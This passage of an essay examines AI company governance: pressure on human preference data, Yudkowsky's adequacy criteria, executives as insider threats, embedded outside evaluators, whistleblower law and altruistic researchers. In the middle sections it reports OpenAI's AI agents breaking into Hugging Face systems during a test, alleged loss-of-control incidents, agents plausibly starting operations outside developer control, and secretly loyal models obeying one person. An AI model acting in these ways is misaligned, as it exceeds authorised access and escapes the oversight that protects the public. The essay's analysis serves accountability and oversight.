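In a common version of this training, a model produces two answers to the same question and a person picks the better one. The developer collects many such choices and trains a second model to predict them. The developer then adjusts the first model so that the second rates its answers highly. Anything that influenced the people's choices, including a wish to please the boss, will therefore influence the finished system.

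Suppose a company asks its researchers to compare two answers to a question about the safety of its own product. One answer is frank about the flaws and the other plays them down. Suppose that 60% of the researchers really think the frank answer better and 40% prefer the reassuring one. When they choose freely, each picks the answer they prefer nine times out of ten and slips up the rest of the time. The share of choices that favour the reassuring answer is then

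0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42,

so the frank answer wins, as it should.

Now suppose that the researchers know a manager reads their choices and wants the product to look good. Those who prefer the reassuring answer pick it 98% of the time, and those who prefer the frank one give in and pick the reassuring answer 70% of the time. The share becomes

0.4 × 0.98 + 0.6 × 0.7 ≈ 0.81.

The company would conclude that its staff strongly favour the reassuring answer, although most of them think it is worse. Collecting more choices made under the same pressure would only make the company more confident in this mistaken conclusion.

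Pressure also makes a single choice weaker evidence of what a person prefers. We can measure this by dividing the probability that someone picks the reassuring answer if they prefer it by the probability that they pick it if they don't. When people choose freely, the ratio is 0.9 to 0.1, or 9. Under pressure it is 0.98 to 0.7, or 1.4. At a ratio of 1, the choice would be no evidence of their preference.

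These figures are invented, but the argument holds as long as the pressure pushes most people the same way. It is also more careful than Taylor's third step, which implies that we can learn nothing about people's values unless they are free. Economists routinely infer what people want from choices limited by a budget, because they know the budget. Similarly, a company in the example that knew the 98% and the 70% could work back from 81% to the true 40%. In practice it probably would not know them, because staff who are afraid to pick the frank answer may also be afraid to say that they felt pressured.

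The constraints to worry about are those that give researchers a reason to favour one judgement over another. Preventing researchers from copying the weights doesn't do this, and neither does requiring a second person to approve code changes. A bonus that depends on the release date might, and so might monitoring that lets managers see who made which choice. A company can keep its security measures and collect researchers' judgements anonymously.

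Developers can also avoid relying on their researchers' judgements. They can gather choices from large numbers of contractors and users, or write a document describing how a model should behave and train the model on it. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish long documents of this kind. If a project learns what people want mainly from outsiders and a public document, pressure on its own researchers corrupts much less of what it learns.

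Taylor could answer that a written specification is exactly her goal *U*, designed by a committee and then imposed. She would have a point. A few employees decide what goes into the document, and if they write under pressure, the effect may reach every conversation the model has. Contractors usually follow the company's instructions on what counts as a good answer, so their choices may reflect what the company wants more than what they want themselves. But outsiders can read a published document, unlike the imaginary committee's goal or a private store of judgements. They can notice that it leaves out friendship and complain, though whether complaining does any good depends on whether the company has to listen.

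Removing the pressure would not solve the whole problem either. Li (2026) notes in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* that alignment strategies tend to treat preferences as concrete manifestations of values, which philosophers increasingly see as a source of shortcomings. For example, a smoker who freely buys cigarettes may value their health more than smoking. Even honest choices can therefore mislead a developer about what people value, although dishonest ones will usually be more misleading.

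### Insufficient or impossible

Taylor also argued in the thread, independently of this theory, that if mainstream policies were sufficient, nobody would need MIRI, because other AI organisations already use those policies. This will persuade only people who already think MIRI is needed. Someone who doubts that could accept her conditional and conclude that mainstream policies are fine. Her argument also conflates an organisation's policies with its research. MIRI might be needed because it studies a neglected problem, even if its rules about passwords and secrets are the same as everyone else's.

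Taylor also denied that the habits of mainstream organisations carry much authority, saying Covid had shown that many of them work against their stated mission. The participant who had restated her argument thought this a weak reply, because an organisation can handle a pandemic badly and still be right about secrecy. Taylor answered that she meant something worse than poor performance, such as banning tests and seizing mask shipments. These examples are a reason not to copy an institution just because it is large and established, but they concern health policy and do not show that limits on access fail.

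The conclusion that ordinary security is not enough is nevertheless well supported. Even perfectly loyal staff would still face Bostrom's control problem, and people outside MIRI can accept that reason too. Defenders of constraints can agree and still support them, because they never claimed that security measures would make an AI friendly.

The argument does not establish the much stronger claim that coercion makes safe AI impossible. To do so, it would have to rule out every project that coerces some of its staff, including one that learns about human values from other people and one in which a few unconstrained researchers catch the mistakes of the rest. Taylor's own essay allows for something like the second. Her objection still supports a narrower warning about pressure on what people report. An organisation that punishes its staff for honest judgements, or teaches them to profess values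 they lack, damages evidence and motives it needs. This is a serious problem even if it falls well short of making success impossible.

She requires that somebody on the project plan from their own values. In most organisations, the person in charge has the most freedom to do this. A chief executive who answers to nobody would fully meet her requirement, even if few other people shared their values.

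## The case for outside checks on those in charge

The person with the most freedom in an organisation usually also writes its security rules. Access limits, vetting and second signatures make staff serve the purposes of whoever sets the rules, and work equally well whether those purposes are good or bad. Suppose an AI company has excellent security and an executive who wants to release a model before the safety team has finished testing it. Access rules keep the early results from most of the staff, and confidentiality rules stop the few who have seen them from warning anyone outside. An engineer who refuses to help loses access to the work, and the executive releases the model with every security measure working as intended.

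Taylor thought that coercion spoils the research. People who worry about leaders can accept that constrained researchers do excellent work, because they are concerned with what the work is for. They ask who controls the project's sponsor, whereas Bostrom's first principal-agent problem was how the sponsor could control the people building the AI.

### Security as one requirement among six

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, treated good security and good leadership as separate requirements. He wrote *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* in November 2017 to answer an AI researcher who had asked what a project worth joining would look like. He thought no existing project qualified. MIRI didn't publish the document until May 2022. Rob Bensinger of MIRI explained in the comments that staff had wanted to release it for years but had never managed a rewrite they were happy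 with.

Yudkowsky's requirement of *trustworthy command* concerns who controls the project's code and ideas, and any AGI it is running, both legally and in practice. At a minimum, the people in control must not oppose the idea of making AGI safe. For command to be adequate, everyone in it, including every board member, must understand how hard and dangerous the task is. The board would also not object if the technical leaders had a way ready to erase the disks in case the board suddenly decided to give the AI to the world.

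*Research closure* is the ability to keep results within a trusted group. Yudkowsky expected a period of at least a year in which a project could build AGI but not yet make it safe enough to use, and in which anyone who obtained the code could remove the safeguards and destroy the world. Adequate closure therefore means sharing information only with the people on the project who need it. This is a reason to hide work from colleagues, and MIRI's published reasons of 2018 did not include one. Yudkowsky wrote it in the year when, by Taylor's account, MIRI became secretive. But he also required everyone on the project to understand and agree with closure. Taylor disagreed with MIRI's security policies and complained that she lacked the information to judge them, so if her account is right, MIRI did not meet this standard.

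*Operational security* covers most of what people mean by security. At the lowest level, strangers can't wander through the building. At the adequate level, a major government couldn't quietly steal the code without an unusual effort, all staff pass checks like those for a government clearance, and the AGI runs in a guarded room on machines with no outside connection. Yudkowsky could imagine a further, military-grade level, but doubted that a project should seek it, because he would find it hard to trust the leadership of any organization able to provide it. Beyond some point, a project might therefore have to give up good leadership to get more security.

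*Common good commitment* applies to leaders and staff alike. The lowest level requires only that they don't openly praise dictatorship with themselves as dictator. At the adequate level, they have enough moral humility to refrain from some things that seem good to them. Yudkowsky cared about this because he expected the first AGI to need such close supervision that its operators could veto every important use of it. He thought that if the operators had bad values and decided, for example, that digital minds had no rights, the result could be permanent and plausibly much worse than human extinction. Strong security would not help, because it would protect the operators' veto.

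His remaining requirements are an *alignment mindset* and *resources*. Somebody able to invent new safety measures must have technical control of the project, and everyone else must expect the work to be terribly difficult. The project also needs enough money, talent and computing power to stay about two years ahead of its rivals, so that it has time to be careful.

The list is one man's view from 2017, and it supports separating security from leadership more than it supports outside checks. Yudkowsky's protection against a reckless board is a technical team that can wipe the disks. His ideal is a project in which no local authority can step in and undo the safety measures. Both arrangements rely on the technical leaders being right, so readers who doubt that they will be have a reason to want someone who can check them too.

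### Executives as insiders

Some security researchers now treat executives as a possible threat. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) examine how someone might secretly alter a model, and regard a sophisticated secret loyalty as the most severe long-term danger. They think foreign states are the most likely attackers and rate insiders as moderately likely, but they single out executives for scrutiny. Senior leaders can often override security controls, can present unusual access as a business need, and may influence the people who review it. Banerjee and Aarne cite Theranos, Enron and the Volkswagen emissions fraud as evidence of the harm that concentrated power can do without accountability. They also point out that junior engineers handle training data and model weights directly and attract less attention than executives, so a company that watches only its leaders could miss a threat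 from its junior staff.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to their company's next AI system before anyone else. Without proper oversight, members of the group could begin to use it for their own ends. They would not have to steal anything or break in, because the company has given them access.

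A leader who needs many helpers will find it hard to hide what they are doing. Suppose that a scheme needs the help of 40 employees, and that each of them, independently, has a 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87,

or about 87%. If the leader needs only three people, it is

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.14,

or about 14%. The 5% is invented, but the calculation is the same one that showed why a short access list protects a secret. A short list protects a leader's misconduct in the same way, and if the leader also picks who is on it, the true chance of a report is probably lower still.

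Capable AI could further reduce the number of helpers needed. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) notes that even dictators have depended on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom might refuse. If AI systems did that work and obeyed one person, this restraint would disappear. Forethought considers the leaders of AI projects the greatest risk for secret loyalties, especially once they have replaced employees with AI systems that obey only them, because there might then be nobody else who knew what they had ordered. Success in alignment research would not remove the danger, because a system that reliably did what its builders intended could do the same for a single builder.

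These are forecasts. The risks Forethought describes depend on AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025, and some also require governments and armies to use it. Banerjee and Aarne likewise thought the models of early 2026 could not yet scheme on someone's behalf. But the forecasts give a company a reason to act while its senior executives still need other people's cooperation, by designing security that holds against those executives, as Forethought recommends. Forethought also recommends that independent groups audit models for secret loyalties and that several parties share access to the strongest systems. It admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections, but argues that no leader can single-handedly remove government oversight and that good protections may keep a tempting opportunity from arising.

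### Two tests of internal checks

Companies have tried to restrain their leaders from within. At OpenAI, a nonprofit board controlled the company, had a duty to its mission and could dismiss its chief executive. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with the directors. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, unless the board resigned and Altman came back. Altman returned as chief executive less than a week after his dismissal, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

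The board had legal control of OpenAI but little practical control, and Yudkowsky had asked for both. This does not show that the directors were right to dismiss Altman. They explained very little to the staff, and a law firm that OpenAI hired to review the affair later found that they had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also found that concerns about product safety or security had not driven their decision. Employees had financial reasons to want him back, as well as loyalty to him. Still, a board is a weak check on a chief executive if it cannot dismiss him without losing almost the whole staff. Employees blocked the board's attempt to remove Altman, which also gives a reason to doubt that employees will stop a bad leader.

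In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied the development of more powerful models to stronger safeguards. In that original version, the company also promised to define the fourth level of its safety scale by the time it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic had not fully done so when it released its first model under level-three protections in May 2025. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic later added that the current policy did set capability thresholds for level four, though it lacked the detailed warning signs promised in the original.

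A much larger change came on 24 February 2026, when a complete rewrite of the policy took effect. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), that the company would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic reasoned that if a careful developer stopped while less careful ones carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It promised instead to publish safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

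Anthropic may well be right about competitors. A pause by one company might achieve little, and a policy that can never be corrected would be a bad one. But the original pledge was supposed to matter most in these conditions, when stopping required a sacrifice and rivals were close. If leaders can rewrite a rule at that point, outsiders can learn from it what the leaders currently intend, but they get little assurance about what the leaders will do later.

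Mikhail Samin made a broader case a few months earlier in a forum essay, *Unless its governance changes, Anthropic is untrustworthy* (2025). He argued that Anthropic's leaders had misled people about their plans, lobbied against useful regulation and let their positions drift, so that nobody could tell what they would do when it mattered most. He wanted the company's own staff to demand answers.

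Some people agree that Anthropic's leaders were either dishonest or careless when they talked about whether the company would advance the most powerful AI, but think that advancing it was probably good. They believe more pressure from staff would have made things worse, because people in AI safety often hold strong and somewhat arbitrary opinions about what a company must never do. Others answer that employees know a good deal about their own company and have a duty to object if, for example, its leaders campaign against regulation.

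The defence depends on the leaders having made a good decision, and part of Samin's complaint is that outsiders have to take such decisions on trust. Even a company with the right strategy has a governance problem if nobody could have corrected a wrong one. But Samin's remedy is also doubtful, because it relies on staff to restrain their leaders. OpenAI's staff had the power to do that in 2023 and used it to bring their leaders back.

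### Bringing outsiders in

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit outside examiners. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed *embedded evaluators*, independent researchers who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Altman promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Two months earlier, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

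According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control in early October over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting approval over the full text of reports. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals, so the negotiators discussed having employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Embedded evaluators are insiders because they have authorised access, and these are the usual measures against insiders. The companies had a reason to consider them, but an employee who sits in on an interview may discourage a colleague from speaking frankly.

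Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported in October 2026 that the company gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as its own risk assessment teams. The access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. This lets METR contradict the company's leaders in public, which no employee can safely do.

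Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic has three tiers, and METR is the only organisation in the highest. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest and needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November 2026. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. It can publish reports and explain how redactions limit its conclusions. But it may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved, and it cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't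 be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for this kind of work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

A more serious limit is the scope of the assessments. METR's first task at OpenAI covers a single large training run, which OpenAI acknowledged is narrower than what METR had proposed. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but observed that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. The assessors may learn a great deal about the models, but they have not been assigned to find out whether an executive overruled a safety team.

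Security rules can get in the way of outside checks, as a dispute at OpenAI shows. The company fired three people who worked on safety, on the grounds that they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote on X that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this. An outsider cannot tell who is right without evidence of what the employees shared, and the public has no neutral finding to rely on, because OpenAI wrote the rule, investigated the alleged breach and chose the punishment. A company that wants outside checks could let someone else judge cases in which an employee's alleged offence was talking to an outside evaluator.

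### What the law can reach

Embedded evaluators work at a company's invitation, which the company can withdraw. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026, has the same weakness. It commits them to internal controls and independent outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The accord may even make it easier for a company to retreat from a stronger promise. In ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says its November programme supports its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz noticed that the company did not mention Altman's earlier pledge of employee-like access, which the programme does not meet.

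A law can bind leaders who have changed their minds. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require developers of the most powerful models to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from models that only their own staff use. Developers must follow the plan and report regularly on those internal risks. But *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither law sets a minimum standard for the plan. A company's leaders therefore largely decide what the plan requires, and they could weaken it if it got in the way of a release, though they would have to do so in public.

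Legislators can also require audits, as in Illinois's SB 315. A company's leaders then no longer decide whether an audit takes place, but they may still have great influence over it if they choose and pay the auditor, or if the law lets them define compliance. An auditor who measures a company against its own weak plan can correctly report that the company complies.

Whistleblower laws protect the people most likely to see a leader do something wrong. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against certain employees who tell the authorities or a superior that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also offer a way to report anonymously inside the company. The protection against retaliation covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical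 safety incidents, so an accountant who finds that an executive has secretly diverted computing power may have to rely on more general laws. SB 53 also does not protect an employee who goes to a newspaper.

In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, that would protect a wider group, including contractors and former employees. Without wider coverage, a leader could avoid protected witnesses by giving a sensitive task to someone outside the safety team. But even a very good law only helps if somebody sees the misconduct, and there may be no witnesses in Forethought's scenario, where AI systems do the work that employees used to do.

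Courts are another outside check, though a slow one. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. OpenAI can contest these allegations. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents it would not have shared voluntarily, but it usually begins after something has gone wrong.

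### Whether outsiders are any better

Outsiders have interests of their own. Evaluators need access, and one that writes a harsh report might not be invited back. According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but companies have given it access and free use of their models. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was to be Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, and Anthropic will fund the evaluation work directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued against such ties. Governments can also want power over AI for reasons unrelated to safety, as Yudkowsky feared.

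However, an outside check can work even if the outsiders aren't selfless. As with a two-person rule, the person checking should be unlikely to fail in the same cases as the person they check. An evaluator who wants a reputation for finding serious problems is useful because the executive wants there to be none. A friendly consultant who wants to keep a contract is much less useful, even if both are equally honest. The outsiders' interests should therefore be kept different from the leaders', for instance by letting someone other than the company choose and pay the evaluators, and by using several evaluators who depend on different funders.

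There is some evidence that evaluators contradict the companies that give them access. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that deals with AI systems automating research, and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One of its criticisms was that a staff survey in the report provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how its questions were worded. Anthropic still gave METR its deepest access five months later. This is encouraging, although one company's good behaviour while the public is watching doesn't show what it would do if a finding threatened a major release.

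Lack of knowledge is a harder problem. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site in total and relied heavily on AI agents to read the material. They admitted that such agents have much worse judgement than human researchers, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, a director at the security firm Suzu Labs said of METR's team at Anthropic that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory, and that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. Trade secrets add to the problem because the details a company most wants to protect are often the ones an evaluator needs.

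Even short visits by outsiders can produce useful findings. In a pilot that ended in August 2026, the safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher into OpenAI, and they found several weaknesses in its internal monitoring, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Outsiders can also compare companies in ways employees can't. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR nonpublic information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small operations outside their developers' control, but could not have made those operations very hard to shut down.

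The objection from ignorance is also much stronger against some kinds of check than others. Judging whether a new model is safe takes rare skills, and an evaluator who has them may still fail. Yudkowsky thought that people without a deep understanding of alignment could not recognise it in others. If so, a board, auditor or ministry would struggle to pick the right expert. But an ordinary auditor with the records and the right to question staff could find out whether a promised test took place before a release, who ordered a safeguard switched off, or whether an executive has access that the rules forbid. Answering these questions takes no theory of alignment, and they bear most directly on a leader's conduct. OpenAI's four assessments leave out most of this work.

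More examiners also mean more people who might leak. If each of METR's six had the same 0.2% yearly chance of leaking as the employees in the earlier example, together they would add at most about 1.2 percentage points to a company's yearly risk. That increase is small enough to accept for a check on people who can override every other control, though the added risk would be far greater if a company admitted hundreds of examiners to its most sensitive secrets.

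Outsiders will still miss things that nobody tells them about. Von Arx wanted assessors to interview employees freely because employees point out what assessors have overlooked. Even an examiner with full legal powers may never ask for a crucial document unless someone who has seen it speaks up, which could end that person's career.

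## The case for relying on altruistic researchers

An employee who risks a career to point an examiner to a hidden document is acting against their own interests, and no security rule can make them do it. The law can reduce the consequences, but the employee still has to care more about the outcome than the job. Some people therefore want AI organisations to choose staff who already share the mission. An organisation with enough such staff might also need fewer rules about what they may see and say.

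### Davis's argument

In 2021, Zack Davis criticised MIRI's internal secrecy as a practice for employers whose staff work against their own interests. He hoped that MIRI's researchers saw the difficulty of alignment (getting an AI system to do what people want) as a fact about the world, and didn't believe in it only while they worked there. A researcher who sees the difficulty will not publish a clever design for AGI, even without a rule against it, because they know what a careless reader might do with it. MIRI would gain little by restricting such people, and the restrictions could take away the advantage over the rest of the world that Davis thought they needed.

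The reply Davis received, that everyone sometimes fails, only partly answers this point. A committed researcher can still leave a laptop on a train, so limits on access are still useful against accidents. But rules meant to prevent accidents can be much less strict than those meant to prevent disloyalty. For example, they can let two colleagues discuss their projects as long as they don't do it in public places such as trains.

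A purely selfish engineer who fully understood the danger might still sell a secret. Suppose the sale would earn the engineer a fortune and raise the chance of a disaster that kills everyone by one in 10,000. The engineer would die in that disaster too, but loggers and deep-sea fishermen accept larger risks for ordinary wages. With eight billion people alive, the added risk amounts to 800,000 expected deaths, nearly all of them other people's. Davis's argument works only for researchers who also care about those deaths.

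### A shared mission in place of a bonus

*Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005) models how much an employer gains from workers who care about the result, such as doctors committed to saving lives and researchers committed to advancing knowledge. An employer hires one worker for a project that either succeeds or fails. The worker chooses an effort *e*, which is also the probability of success and lowers the worker's utility by *e*²/2. The employer can't observe effort, so it pays a fixed wage and adds a bonus *b* if the project succeeds. Success is worth *π* to the employer and, apart from any money, *θ* to the worker, where *θ* is zero for someone who cares only about pay.

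The worker therefore chooses *e* to maximise

*e*(*b* + *θ*) − *e*²/2,

which gives *e* = *b* + *θ*. Caring about the result has exactly the same effect on effort as a bonus of the same size, but costs the employer nothing. The employer keeps *π* − *b* from each success, so it chooses *b* to maximise (*π* − *b*)(*b* + *θ*). The best bonus is

*b* = (*π* − *θ*)/2,

or zero if the worker values success at least as much as the employer does.

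If success is worth 0.6 to the employer, a worker who cares only about money gets a bonus of 0.3 and succeeds 30% of the time. If the worker also values success itself at 0.2, the bonus falls to 0.2 but the chance of success rises to 40%. The employer's expected gain, before paying the fixed wage, rises from 0.09 to 0.16.

These formulas assume that the worker has no better offer elsewhere. If rival employers pay well, the bonus has to rise, although a worker who shares the mission will still accept less than one who doesn't. Besley and Ghatak think this fits the evidence from American hospitals. For-profit hospitals rely more on performance bonuses for managers than nonprofit hospitals do, and nonprofit hospitals tied managers' pay more closely to financial results as competition increased.

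The worker has to care about the particular employer's mission, not just be altruistic in general. One altruistic AI researcher may think the safest course is to stop building more powerful systems, while another thinks it is to build them before someone less careful does. Only the second will work hard at a company that is racing to be first. In the model, employers and workers with the same mission end up together because they can produce more than mismatched pairs.

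A good match can also break down if the employer changes the mission after hiring. Besley and Ghatak suggest a board of trustees as protection against this. They also observe that motivated staff make an organisation slow to change, which they mostly treat as a drawback. It could be an advantage at an AI company whose leaders are tempted to skip a safety test, because staff who joined for the sake of safety will work less willingly if the test is skipped.

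Besley and Ghatak's model supports less of Davis's argument than it seems to. The worker in it can be lazy but can't leak a secret or put a secret loyalty into an AI model. The economic model therefore explains why a company might pay smaller bonuses to people who share its mission, but not why it should let them copy the weights. Caring about others can prevent theft too, as with the engineer who refused to sell the weights when monitoring was weak. But the company would have to know which workers care about others, and Besley and Ghatak assume that it does.

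### What ten people could do

A company can benefit from having some altruists even if most of its staff are not. In *Ten people on the inside*, Buck Shlegeris (2025) of Redwood Research imagines an AI company that is in a great hurry and talks about risk without taking it very seriously. Ten of its employees are really worried that its AI systems could escape human control. Shlegeris thinks these ten could substantially reduce the danger if they were very thoughtful. They could gather evidence of the risk to persuade colleagues and put safeguards in place themselves. Because they would have little influence, their safeguards would have to use few resources and not make anyone else's work harder, or the company would undo them.

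These ten people would be useful because they would do safety work that their employer hasn't thought of or doesn't want. Rules and bonuses wouldn't get this work done, because employers use them for tasks they have already thought of and want done.

Several readers thought Shlegeris was too hopeful. One objected that almost anything useful the group did would affect other people's work, and that ten safety researchers chosen at random would probably accomplish little. Shlegeris sometimes imagined the group having 3% of the company's computing power, but this reader guessed 0.3%. Another reader pointed out that a company might compartmentalise information between departments, so that the ten couldn't check what the riskiest teams were doing. Ten could still be much better than none, but that depends on their being unusually skilled at office politics and on the company letting them see enough.

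### Telling altruists from imitators

Anyone who wants a job at a company that hires for its mission has a reason to claim to believe in that mission, and if the company also relaxes its rules for believers, so does a spy. Sincerity doesn't entirely solve the problem because, as Taylor argued, people who profess altruism may be hiding some of their preferences even from themselves.

A common answer is to look at what people give up. One commenter on *OpenAI employees*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, thought that people prove their benevolence by repeatedly paying real costs to help others, without getting anything back except the help of people who care about the same things. A pay cut is one such cost. Suppose that half of a company's applicants share its mission and that it offers well below the market rate. If 60% of the sincere applicants accept and only 10% of the others do, the share of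 sincere people among those who accept is

0.30 / (0.30 + 0.05) ≈ 0.86,

or about 86%, up from 50%. These figures are invented, but any cost that sincere people accept more readily will raise the share.

Lower pay raises the share of staff who care about the mission, but it doesn't show whether any particular person does. About one in seven of the new staff still doesn't share the mission, and they may include the most dangerous people. A spy who gets a second salary from a government will accept the pay cut, and so will someone who expects the job to lead to a fortune elsewhere. Low pay also turns away sincere people with debts or children. A company can learn more by watching how someone behaves over several years, especially when honesty is inconvenient, but it has to decide what that person can access long before then. Selecting for altruism therefore works best when the company also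 limits access, so that a mistake about one person doesn't expose everything.

### What power does to good intentions

Even a perfect test of altruism would only measure how altruistic someone was on the day they took it. In essays he wrote in 2008, Yudkowsky argued that power can change people who sincerely meant well, so that an honest young revolutionary becomes a tyrant. He gave an evolutionary explanation, in which ancestors who honestly promised to rule better than the old chief could win followers, and those who then used the position to benefit their own families left more descendants.

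Yudkowsky described the human brain as corrupted hardware. It can lead a person to think that seizing power would be best for everyone when it would mainly benefit that person. He concluded that people should refuse to cheat their way into power even when cheating seems likely to do good.

This may sound odd, since it asks people to ignore their own best judgement, but a calculation shows the sense in it. Suppose that breaking a rule to take control of an AI project would really do good in one case out of 100. Suppose that an ambitious but sincere person recognises 90% of those good cases, and wrongly sees a good case in 20% of the rest. When it seems to them that they should take control, the chance that they are right is

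0.009 / (0.009 + 0.198) ≈ 0.04,

or about 4%. They would do much better to follow the rule, although their judgement is right four times out of five.

The evolutionary story is hard to test, and the example's result depends mostly on the 20% figure, which is invented. The argument also applies mainly to people near power. It is a good reason to check a chief executive who claims to be an altruist, but not much of a reason to distrust Shlegeris's ten, who have hardly any power to abuse.

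Employees without power can still change, though less visibly. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, a forum post about work at the leading AI companies, warns that long hours among equally well-paid colleagues make it hard to keep thinking clearly about safety. It also argues that safety researchers help these companies look responsible and recruit idealists. One LessWrong user described a friend at OpenAI who had thought hard about the job and decided that the work was good. A few months after leaving, the friend was aghast at concerns they had earlier dismissed. When Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026, he wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let one's values govern one's actions (Entrepreneur, *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026).

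One reply to the forum post was that the companies will probably carry on anyway, with people who care less. Colleagues' beliefs tend to converge over time, so a company where some people argue persuasively that AI could kill everyone will take the danger more seriously than one where nobody does. That seems plausible, but ten such people in a company of a thousand may instead end up thinking like everyone else.

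An altruist who accepts Yudkowsky's argument has a reason to want constraints on themselves. If they worry about what they might later talk themselves into, they can ask now for a second person to approve their decisions. Relying on altruistic researchers is therefore compatible with constraining them, and a researcher's willingness to accept a check may be some evidence of good motives.

### Three physicists

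Even real and lasting altruism can lead someone to break the rules. During the Second World War, the United States did much of the design work for the first atomic bombs at Los Alamos, New Mexico, as part of the Manhattan Project. Three physicists there acted on principle against their employer's wishes.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, joined the Manhattan Project because he feared Germany would build a bomb first. He asked to leave in late 1944, when he learned that Germany had given up the attempt. Security officers had a file accusing him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union, and he had to show them it was wrong. He agreed not to tell his colleagues his real reason for leaving. He kept the project's secrets, spent decades campaigning against nuclear weapons, and shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

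Klaus Fuchs, a refugee from Nazi Germany and a convinced communist, gave Soviet agents detailed information about the plutonium bomb. He confessed in 1950 and went to prison. He said he had used his Marxist philosophy to divide his mind into two compartments, so that he could be a good friend to people he was deceiving. Theodore Hall was 19 when he approached the Soviets. He later said he had feared what the United States might do if no other country had the bomb. American investigators suspected him but never charged him. Neither man knew about the other, so the Soviets could check their reports against each other. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely copied the American design.

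Money would not have kept Fuchs or Hall loyal, because they leaked out of concern for other people. A researcher at an AI company who fears that one company or country will control superintelligent AI might leak the weights to prevent it, for much the same reason as Hall.

Hall and Rotblat both worried about how governments would use the bomb after Germany's defeat, but they differed in what they thought they were entitled to do about it. Rotblat stopped helping and kept his promise of secrecy, while Hall decided, at 19, to change the balance of power between two states. A company that chooses people only for how much they care about humanity could hire someone like either man.

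### The unilateralist's curse

The most mistaken member of a group can harm it even when everyone has good motives. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider several people who all want the common good and could each take a step that affects everyone. If each acts on their own judgement, the step will be taken more often than is best.

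Suppose that ten well-meaning researchers can each leak a model's weights, and that the leak would in fact do harm. Each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it good. The chance that at least one of them acts is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65,

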